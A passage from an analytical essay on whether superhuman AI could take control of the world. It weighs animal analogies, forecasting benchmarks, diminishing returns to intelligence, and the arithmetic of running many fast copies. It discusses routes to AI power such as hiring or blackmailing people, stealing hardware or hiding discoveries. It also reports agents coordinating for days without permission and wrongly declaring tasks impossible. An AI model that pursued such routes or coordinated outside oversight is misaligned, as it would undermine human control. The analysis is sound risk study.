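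### Power from accumulated knowledge

A separate problem with the chimpanzee comparison is that human power may not come from individual intelligence at all. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations (Harvard Magazine, 2023). On this view, an inventor draws on a "cultural brain" that no single person could have built.

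Some of the evidence comes from explorers stranded in unfamiliar country. In 1854 Isaac Strain led an American expedition into the Darien jungle in what is now Panama. His men were motivated, cooperative and well supplied at the start, but they could not learn the basics of finding food there. They lacked knowledge that local people had built up over generations, and their intelligence did not make up for it.

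Grace illustrates the idea with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Modern geniuses live much as Bob does. The intelligence of many other people, possibly including Alice, produced most of what Bob enjoys. He also benefits from better coordination through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice could at best attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

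Human history supports the same conclusion. People had roughly their present brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they had cities or metal tools. People with fire and spears had spread across most of the world before anyone farmed, so some sceptics go too far when they argue that for most of that time people were no more powerful than chimpanzees. But the largest gains in power came within the last few thousand years, too recently for better brains to explain them.

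In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor draw a broader conclusion. They think a single scale of intelligence across species is poorly defined, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Modern humans would count as "superintelligent" next to their distant ancestors because they have better technology, though their biology is much the same. They think AI continues this trend, so an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. This is persuasive as long as the systems do what their users want. If a system acted against its users, its abilities would add to its own power instead of theirs.

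Grace argues that because culture is so important, a system somewhat more intelligent than a person should not be able to produce better weapons than a whole society can. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

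Grace notes an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If mathematics problems came in levels of difficulty and no human could solve one above level 9, humanity as a whole couldn't solve a level 10 problem either, but a system only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve one. The value of a modest advantage therefore depends on whether many ordinary contributions can replace one exceptional one.

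### What culture needs from a brain

Defenders of the species comparison can reply that culture depends on intelligence. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to use language as a human child does. Access to human knowledge was not enough for these chimpanzees without human brains, just as human brains were not enough for Strain's men without local knowledge. Human power seems to depend on brains and culture together, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two produced it.

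The human abilities that made culture possible are also very general. As MIRI points out, humans did not evolve separate brain parts for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry. Whatever lets people build submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved to solve quite different problems. This is a good reason to think that a general mental advantage can eventually bring powers nobody foresaw, though in humans this took a very long time.

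Grace doubts that AI will repeat the jump from chimpanzee to human when it passes the human level. The small changes that separated humans from other primates may have mainly improved communication, so that discoveries could spread and accumulate. AI systems learn from human writing, so they get this benefit well before they exceed human intelligence.

The same fact makes AI systems stronger competitors than Alice. A new system does not have to rediscover rope or the wheel, because it can learn from much of what humanity has written down. Grace guesses that AI will be superhuman at cultural learning, a question Patel discussed with Henrich in March 2025. On this account, AI might compete with people more successfully than its individual intelligence would suggest.

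But a lot of useful knowledge is unwritten. People also learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and a factory's owner can benefit from its builders' work even if nobody could explain every part of the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, which AI systems would have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. An AI system might learn these things too, but that depends on people letting it work among them.

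An inheritance that both sides share also gives neither an advantage. Humans kept the full benefit of their discoveries because chimpanzees could not use them, but people can use many of an AI system's discoveries. Grace expects systems that are only moderately better than humans to sell their work in the same economy as everyone else, just as households sell their labour rather than try to build a separate civilisation. A gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees would open only if AI systems kept important discoveries secret, or if people could not understand or apply them.

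### Gnats, cats and emus

Both sides also use other animals as evidence. Yudkowsky relied on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are also more intelligent than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but do not control either.

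Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and don't clearly control the environment more than gnats do. This example shows that a more intelligent species does not automatically dominate a less intelligent one. It is weaker evidence about who would win a conflict, because elephants and gnats mostly want different things and an elephant would gain little from ruling gnats. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better example of conflict, since leopards eat chimpanzees, which gives the chimpanzees a strong reason to stop them.

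These cases make humans an exception that needs explaining. Intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, or only in a species that accumulates knowledge. Either way, control does not rise steadily with intelligence across animal species, so there is no such trend to extend from humans to AI.

Cegłowski uses animals to argue that even a huge lead in intelligence can fail. In his Idle Words talk, the physically disabled Stephen Hawking can't talk his cat into a carrier, and an AI system without a body would have the same problem with people. Cegłowski adds that Albert Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be using his strength rather than his knowledge of physics, and the cat might still fight hard.

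MIRI answers that Hawking could hire someone to catch the cat. An AI system with an internet connection could likewise trade shares, send emails and pay people to do physical work. Einstein could train the cat with rewards instead of using force, if he had time. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they understand language, act on abstract ideas, and can be hired or blackmailed.

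These are good answers to the claim that a system needs a body. But hiring someone requires money and a person willing to take the job, so it depends on the cooperation that the objection says AI systems may lack. Training the cat doesn't require other people's cooperation, but it takes time and control over the cat's food. The cat in the story already depends on its owner for food and shelter, so it may win the fight over the carrier and still have little control over its life.

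Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army's attempt to massacre emus in the 1930s. Soldiers went after the birds with machine guns, but the emus scattered and avoided open battle, and Cegłowski declares them the winners. He tells the story as a joke, but it also shows that a group can fail even with superior technology and far more ability than one clever person. It does not show that Australia was unable to defeat the emus, because the aim was to protect farmers' crops and the country could give up without serious harm.

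MIRI replies that the more intelligent side tends to win repeated contests because it adapts. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also developed genetically modified mosquitoes that have only sons, who pass on the same trait, which could eventually leave a population without females. MIRI concludes that human dominance over other species is imperfect but growing as knowledge accumulates.

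This is a strong answer to the emu example, but it applies less well to a struggle between people and AI. Rats can't study a new trap and pass on detailed instructions for avoiding it. People who survived a failed attempt by an AI system could investigate it, change their defences and use other AI systems to help. Repetition would favour the system only if it learned faster than people did, or if it won before they could learn. Progress against rats and mosquitoes also took generations of shared research, so it is as much evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge as for the power of intelligence.

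### Which comparison fits AI better

An AI system somewhat more capable than the best humans would resemble a gifted person among other people more than a human among chimpanzees. It would begin inside an existing society, learn from the same books as everyone else, and need people's money or permission for much of what it did. People could also understand its proposals and use many of its inventions. None of this is true of humans' relationship to chimpanzees.

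Differences between people become a weaker guide to an AI system's power as the system gets further ahead of humans. Nobody has observed intelligence far beyond the human range, so extending the human data to a superintelligence assumes that additional intelligence keeps having the same effect. The effect could be smaller, if additional intelligence stops helping, or much larger, if the system can do things that no group of humans can. The comparison with chimpanzees does include a large gap, but it is a single case in which better brains and accumulated culture worked together, so we cannot tell from it how much power either would have brought alone.

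Both comparisons also have the weakness of treating intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues against ranking all minds on one scale. An AI system could be outstanding in general and still fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and a high IQ test score would not show that it has broad abilities. Such a system might be much better than people at designing a weapon but worse at judging whom to trust with it. Its chance of taking control would then depend on which tasks its plan required and whether people could do those tasks for it, and comparisons with Einstein's brain or a chimpanzee's cannot settle either question.

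## Whether more intelligence keeps paying off

One version of the objection holds that intelligence eventually brings diminishing returns in the tasks that lead to power, such as running a company or planning a war. A superintelligence would then do little better at them than an able person. This could happen because the future is too unpredictable, because nobody has the information the task requires, or because people already perform close to the limit.

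### Unpredictable systems

Barak and Edelman argue mainly from unpredictability. A skilled forecaster with plenty of data does much better than a crude rule over a short period, but small errors grow over time until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple one, such as the seasonal average. This is true of weather forecasts and seems to be true of economic ones. Barak and Edelman expect the same wherever many people react to one another.

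Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions so easy that a rule of thumb answers them and questions so hard that statistical models do no better than random guessing. Effort improves forecasts on the questions in between. Barak and Edelman place engineering, law and medicine in this middle range, and the decisions of chief executives and politicians among the problems that are too hard. They use this to explain why Swedish leaders have lower test scores than doctors.

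A simple model shows how quickly better information stops helping. Suppose that a forecaster's error doubles every week, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the ordinary variation in the thing forecast. If the starting error is a fraction e of that variation, the forecast lasts

T = log₂(1/e)

weeks. With a starting error of one part in 1,000, that is about ten weeks. Measurements a thousand times better, accurate to one part in a million, add only about ten more weeks, and so does the next thousandfold improvement. To see a full year ahead, the forecaster would need a starting error of about one part in 4.5 quadrillion. Better reasoning can correct mistakes in the forecaster's model, but it can't slow the doubling, which is a property of the system.

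Nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors double in politics, and Barak and Edelman do not mean chaos in the strict mathematical sense. Some totals are also predictable when the details are not, as when an insurer estimates how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. Wealth and technology have grown for two centuries without falling back to an average, so a plan to get rich or build better machines need not depend on a long chain of exact predictions. Barak and Edelman could answer that a simple trend line captures most of what anyone can predict about such growth, leaving little for great skill to add. That is plausible for predicting the trend, but less so for inventing the next machine.

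The journalist Timothy Lee extends the argument to biology in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new forms of life. But in the same book they argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principle of natural selection. Lee thinks that organisms, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to understand fully, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time and often fail.

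Lee has found a tension in the book, but prediction and design are different tasks. An engineer can build an aircraft that flies in most weather without being able to predict every gust of wind. Likewise, someone designing an organism can look for designs that tolerate errors. Finding out whether a design works would still take experiments, so Lee's point about time holds.

### Missing information

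In Gray Mirror, Yarvin uses an example from the physicist Richard Feynman about guessing the length of the Emperor of China's nose. In Yarvin's version, nobody has seen the nose because the emperor always wears a mask. A very intelligent AI system could study DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, and might make a better guess than any person. But the emperor's doctor would always get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

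Suppose that the best possible estimate from the DNA and the portraits has a correlation of 0.8 with the true nose length. Its typical error is then √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, of the standard deviation of nose lengths in the population. A poor reasoner will have a larger error, but even a perfect one can't get below 0.6, because the evidence doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

Yarvin applies the idea to hacking. The right request would surely give an attacker control of some servers on the internet, but he doubts that even an infinite intelligence would be infinitely better at finding it. A reader of his post replied with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that sat for years in public, widely used code before anyone noticed it. Everyone had the information needed to find the flaw and lacked only the insight. Hacking is therefore a weaker example than the nose, except where the attacker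 can't see the code or doesn't know how the target has set up its systems.

A would-be ruler needs to know both how a government works and what the people in it would do. Public records contain a lot about how it works, and a more intelligent reader could learn more from them. But they don't show which generals would refuse an order, and the generals may not know themselves.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

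Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful person never loses. Grace gives forks as a less obvious example. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. If today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be, even the most brilliant designer can add only the last 5%.

Other tasks leave a lot of room to do better than people. People are slow at arithmetic because they can hold only a few digits in mind, so it was perhaps foreseeable that calculators would do far better. Grace notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and a mind that borrows methods in this way has probably not reached the limit of how well the task can be done. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the tasks that matter, but regards the question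 as open.

Whether more intelligence makes for much better persuasion is disputed. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, because being smarter than a dog does little to help a person talk it out of a bone. Yarvin adds that a message works only if its recipient is willing to act on it. A computer administrator will ignore a strange line of text in a log file, however brilliant its author. These are fair limits on what a single message can achieve, but AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters, so human persuaders had not reached them.

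Yarvin also believes that few useful patterns remain for anyone more intelligent than a very smart human to find. Recent results in mathematics are evidence against this. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that he had doubted language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they now solve important open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had worked hard on these problems without solving them. But a proof requires no new measurements and has no opponent, so room for improvement in mathematics is only weak evidence of room for improvement in winning elections.

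### A firm led by an AI

Barak and Edelman test their view with an imaginary contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other completely. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI system can make plans lasting years, and ask whether this would give the AI-run firm a decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman expect that a firm run by an AI would not outcompete one run by a human with AI advisers, because both firms can use AI for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. The AI-run firm's only extra asset is its strategy. If the AI can explain the strategy, for example that selling a product at a loss will win market share, an AI adviser could suggest it to the human executive too. If the AI can't explain it, the reason may be that the case for it is a huge tree of moves and countermoves,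 like a chess program's case for sacrificing its queen. Such a plan depends on too many predictions to be much use in an unpredictable world. An AI executive might instead have superhuman intuition that it can't put into words. Barak and Edelman can't rule this out, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward is

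(1 − p)^H.

If each step has a 1% chance of failing, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. A plan of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position, whereas a company can't go back to last year and try again. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, but then someone has to be able to recognize progress.

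Chess is an awkward precedent for the human executive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the person would have nothing to add. They can answer that business is far less predictable than chess, but that answer relies on their main claim about unpredictability. The imaginary contest therefore illustrates that claim without adding separate evidence for it.

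Lee points out that a person playing against a chess program can win about half the time by following the advice of a second copy. He therefore thinks people should ask whether the best AI system will be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best one. Grace makes a similar comparison. She expects an independent AI system to have the smallest advantage in large, one-off decisions, where a person has time to consult a tool, and a larger one when a situation changes quickly.

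Advice protects people only if the adviser serves their interests, and someone who plays every move a program recommends is no longer choosing the moves. A human-led firm could keep up with an AI-led rival while its chief executive approved whatever its AI adviser proposed, but AI would then be making the decisions in both firms. Lee expects that leading models can be copied and the copies given different goals, so that some would help defend people. Diminishing returns to intelligence do not show whether developers can do this reliably, which is a question about alignment.

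In early 2026, Barak wrote in *State of AI safety* that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is compatible with the 2022 essay, which predicted great advances in software, hacking and science, and a lag only in long-term strategy.

### Beating an opponent and changing the contest

Diminishing returns matter less in a contest. A forecaster who sees eleven weeks ahead is barely better than one who sees ten, but may still buy grain before the other does. Grace counts competitive tasks among those with a lot of headroom because the winner needs only to outperform the opponent. She adds that such contests are often zero-sum, so both sides can keep improving without either ending up better off.

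Trading illustrates both points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That would mean the money doubled about every two weeks. He did not expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. A modest edge can compound quickly, but only until the opportunities run out or competitors catch up.

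An agent can also act to reduce its uncertainty. If it wants to know the length of the nose of Yarvin's emperor, it can pay the emperor's doctor to tell it. In the model of doubling errors, a planner who takes new measurements every week starts each week with a small error again. The planner still can't foresee next year, but may not need to, just as a driver can cross a continent without predicting the traffic at the far end. The planner does need to be able to change course, so plans that keep several options open survive surprises better than Barak and Edelman's elaborate trees of moves.

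A commenter on the essay argued that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, whereas the essay has to rule out all of them. If a system had ten plans, each with an independent 10% chance of success, and could try them all, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. But real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one would warn people, who might shut the system down before it tried another.

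Someone with power can control what happens instead of predicting it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the writer Carissa Véliz's observation that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A dictator who has jailed the opposition does not need a good election forecast. But this helps those who already have power, and a system that starts with almost none would first have to get it some other way.

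Technology can also change what the contest is about. The physicists of the Manhattan Project changed what a single aircraft could do, which a measure of the room for improvement in conventional bombing would have missed. But Lee argues that the power the bomb brought went to Roosevelt and Truman rather than to the physicists. A system that invented a decisive weapon would also need factories and materials, and would have to stop the people who supplied them from keeping the weapon.

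### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments test fairly directly whether human ability is near its limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and that people have nearly reached that limit. Astral Codex Ten calls this a great test case. If AI systems match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, forecasting may have a ceiling near that level. If they keep improving, there may be more room to surpass people at other skills than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

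One such test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records. On its index, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100, but nobody knows how much higher they could go, because chance limits how well anyone can predict events.

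In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a lot. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

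Newer models forecast clearly better than older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compares them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were then 0.017 ahead, or about one more year of progress at that rate.

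The comparison has a serious weakness. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

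ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. Market prices may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict, though the founder's profits on Kalshi suggest that some prices contain large errors. Traders can choose to bet only when a price looks wrong, while the benchmark also includes questions whose prices are nearly right.

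The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots, then compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. Wilson (2026) added the summer season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

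| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals' lead almost disappeared within a year. Individually they kept more of it, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The small gain between the two 2026 seasons could easily be chance, so it does not show whether AI is levelling off at the human level or about to pass it.

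Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) identifies the choice of model as the largest factor in a bot's performance. But forecasting scores did not rise steadily with a model's general strength. When Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions in the spring, GPT-5.1 came first, averaging 11.3 points. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, close to the older o3's 8.5, and the margins of error overlapped. Adding more bots did not make up for weaker ones. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

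Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched the best human forecasters without clearly surpassing them. But we would also expect these results if AI were passing through the human level on its way to surpassing it. Even at equal accuracy, AI can have an advantage in speed. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

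### How far forecasting resembles politics

The questions in these tournaments mostly concern the next few weeks or months, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument is about plans that take years. A leader deciding what to do also needs to know what would happen *if* the government raised a tax or the company cut a price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

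Unprecedented events are also hard to forecast. Earlier in 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one. An attempted takeover would also be unprecedented, so neither the system planning it nor the people defending against it could rely much on past cases.

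Forecasters also don't have to carry out a plan or keep allies loyal while rivals try to stop them. Trading is a little closer to running a business, because a trader chooses where to risk money and competes with others who adapt. But anyone with money can trade, and a winning trade pays automatically. A politician with an excellent forecast still has to persuade other people to act on it.

To study decisions more directly, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Unlike an election, a saved game can be replayed with one decision changed, so researchers can see what difference that decision made.

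## Speed, copies and coordination

Many defenders of the risk argument reply that comparisons with Einstein or chimpanzees wrongly treat AI as a single mind. Unlike a human genius, who can't be duplicated and can work only part of each day, an AI system can run day and night in many copies. Some copies can think faster than any person, and developers can give every copy what one of them has learned.

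### Lone geniuses and large groups

The reply starts from the objectors' own point that great works come from large groups. In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski calls this the argument from *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s television comedy in which a brilliant professor never manages to get himself and his fellow castaways home. As MIRI summarises the argument, a civilisation's power comes from combining many people's intelligence and experience, and a genius working alone can't do much.

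Grace makes the same point with the Manhattan Project. The "mythically smart" John von Neumann joined its 100,000 workers, but he did not reduce several years of work to an afternoon. She thinks a few people may have kept the project from taking twice as much labour, but suspects they were mostly those running it. Anyone who expects a system somewhat smarter than one person to outdo such a group is, in her words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She expects such a system to contribute substantially to one research project at most.

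But Grace says a system will not produce results on the scale of a society "unless it is a society-scale entity", and MIRI argues that AI could easily be one. MIRI pictures a data centre with an Einstein on every blade (a thin computer mounted in a rack), rather than one colossal Einstein. A single rack would then hold several villages of Einsteins. Adding another would require only more hardware and a copy of the code, without job interviews or years of education.

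The copies could also pool their experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years sees 100,000 patients. By MIRI's estimate, Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its data would gain about 50,000 years of medical experience. That figure is generous, because a medical record leaves out much of what a doctor notices in the room, but no human doctor could read even a small part of those records.

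### The arithmetic of copies and speed

Let N be the number of copies, s their speed of thought compared with a person's, and h the hours each copy runs per week. If a person works 40 hours a week, the copies produce

N × s × h / 40

person-years of thought in each calendar year. A copy that never stops runs 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a full-time job even at human speed.

Suppose the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years, and that all of this work was thinking that could be split among any number of workers. The table shows how long different numbers of copies would need if each were as good as an average member of the project.

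| Copies | Speed | Person-years per calendar year | Time for 300,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 71,000 years |
| 1 | 50 | 210 | 1,400 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 420,000 | 9 months |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 210 million | 13 hours |

The last row uses numbers from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, one company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

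Grace is right about a single system, which would need over a thousand years even at 50 times human speed. MIRI is right that enough copies could change this completely. But the table greatly exaggerates what copies could have done for the Manhattan Project, because most of its workers built and ran industrial plants, and faster thinking would not have done that physical work.

### How many agents the hardware could run

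Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how much work the AI hardware built from 2025 to 2027 could do. They write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, calculate how many chips those shipments could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

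Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that between 33 and 171 million agents could run simultaneously on the most capable models. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper and more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

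These figures count only hours. Agents often work much faster than people, which would raise the total, but an hour of their work is not always worth an hour of a skilled person's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A million agents that each do about two thirds of a job are not equivalent to 650,000 good employees if the work is unusable without the missing third.

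An older method avoids the problem of speed by counting output. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the amount of text that AI systems process in a day with the amount a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. The resulting estimate was about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do.

No single system would run on all this hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With the same share of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate, the three companies could run enough agents to match the working hours of 28 to 210 million people. Paying customers would use many of those hours.

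Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. Even so, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects demand for agents to exceed supply soon if current trends continue, which would raise prices. MIRI's phrase about "just copying code" leaves out this cost. To run another million copies of itself, a system would have to rent scarce hardware, steal it, or displace customers, who would notice that their agents had stopped.

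### Steps that cannot be hurried

Some parts of a project take as long as they take, however much thinking anyone does. Suppose a project lasts T months and a share f of that time goes on waiting for experiments, construction or other people's decisions. If thinking becomes k times faster, whether through speed or by dividing the work among copies, the project lasts

T × (f + (1 − f) / k).

For a three-year project, this gives the following durations in months.

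| Share of time that nobody can hurry | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 19.8 | 18.4 | 18 |

If waiting takes up half the project, thinking 50 times faster rather than 10 saves less than a month and a half, so a much faster thinker can finish only slightly sooner.

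The economist Phil Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several improvements, one after another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds that better tools can reduce the waiting. For example, with an accurate enough simulation of the production line, engineers could test many changes at once. The share f is therefore not fixed, but somebody has to build the tools that lower it.

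According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, any drug that regulators approve through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, so under current rules AI is unlikely to have contributed to products on sale by then. Epoch AI expects physical research to advance less than digital research for a similar reason. Robots would help with physical work, but factories have to build each one, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

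Even research done entirely on computers can run into limits, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. A calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula,

output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. An estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing implies that ρ is about −0.4. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the term with L shrinks to nothing and output approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Unlimited researchers would then make progress only about six times faster. But nobody has shown that AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, and with ρ at −0.1 the same formula gives a limit of about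 1,000.

How much these delays would protect people depends on what a system is trying to do. Building a new weapon takes time because it requires materials, factories and tests. Searching software for flaws involves hardly any waiting, and many copies can search different programs at once. Persuasion falls in between. A million copies could talk to a million voters in an evening, but they couldn't make a cautious president decide sooner. A threat model that relies on speed and copies is therefore more plausible when its critical steps are digital and easy to divide among the copies.

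### How well copies work together

Dividing work is difficult. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product, but a research team gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. Trammell therefore argues that a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

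Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who famously disagreed about it. A simple formula shows how much this matters when copies pool their judgements. If n copies are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, their average is as reliable as that of

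n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent judges, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth ten. The formula doesn't apply when copies work on separate tasks, such as translating different books, but it does apply to a shared decision about strategy, where a mistake could ruin the whole plan.

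AI teams have some advantages over human ones. New copies start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell also presumes they won't be tempted to leave and start a rival company. He expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together when AIs replace human researchers, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams.

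Experience with large groups of agents is less encouraging so far. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, agents do best on very large but relatively straightforward engineering projects. In big teams they sometimes convince themselves of something false, such as that a task is impossible, and stay convinced. They are also bad at delegating. A lead agent may guess at the details and give another agent overly specific instructions when it would have done better to let that agent work the problem out. The post attributes these problems to training that does not yet target this kind of teamwork. If that is correct, the weakness may be temporary, since developers have a strong commercial reason to train agents to manage each other well. These are one observer's impressions, though, and a controlled comparison would be better evidence. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups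 of agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

AI agents can also work together when nobody has asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes many agents coordinating over several days without permission. So people can't rely on poor teamwork to stop agents from acting together.

### Nations and firms

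Patel thinks intelligence matters more for the power of groups than for the power of individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

Patel takes the general idea from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Jones thinks this is because intelligence benefits other people too. More intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, so they can organise enormous projects such as making semiconductors.

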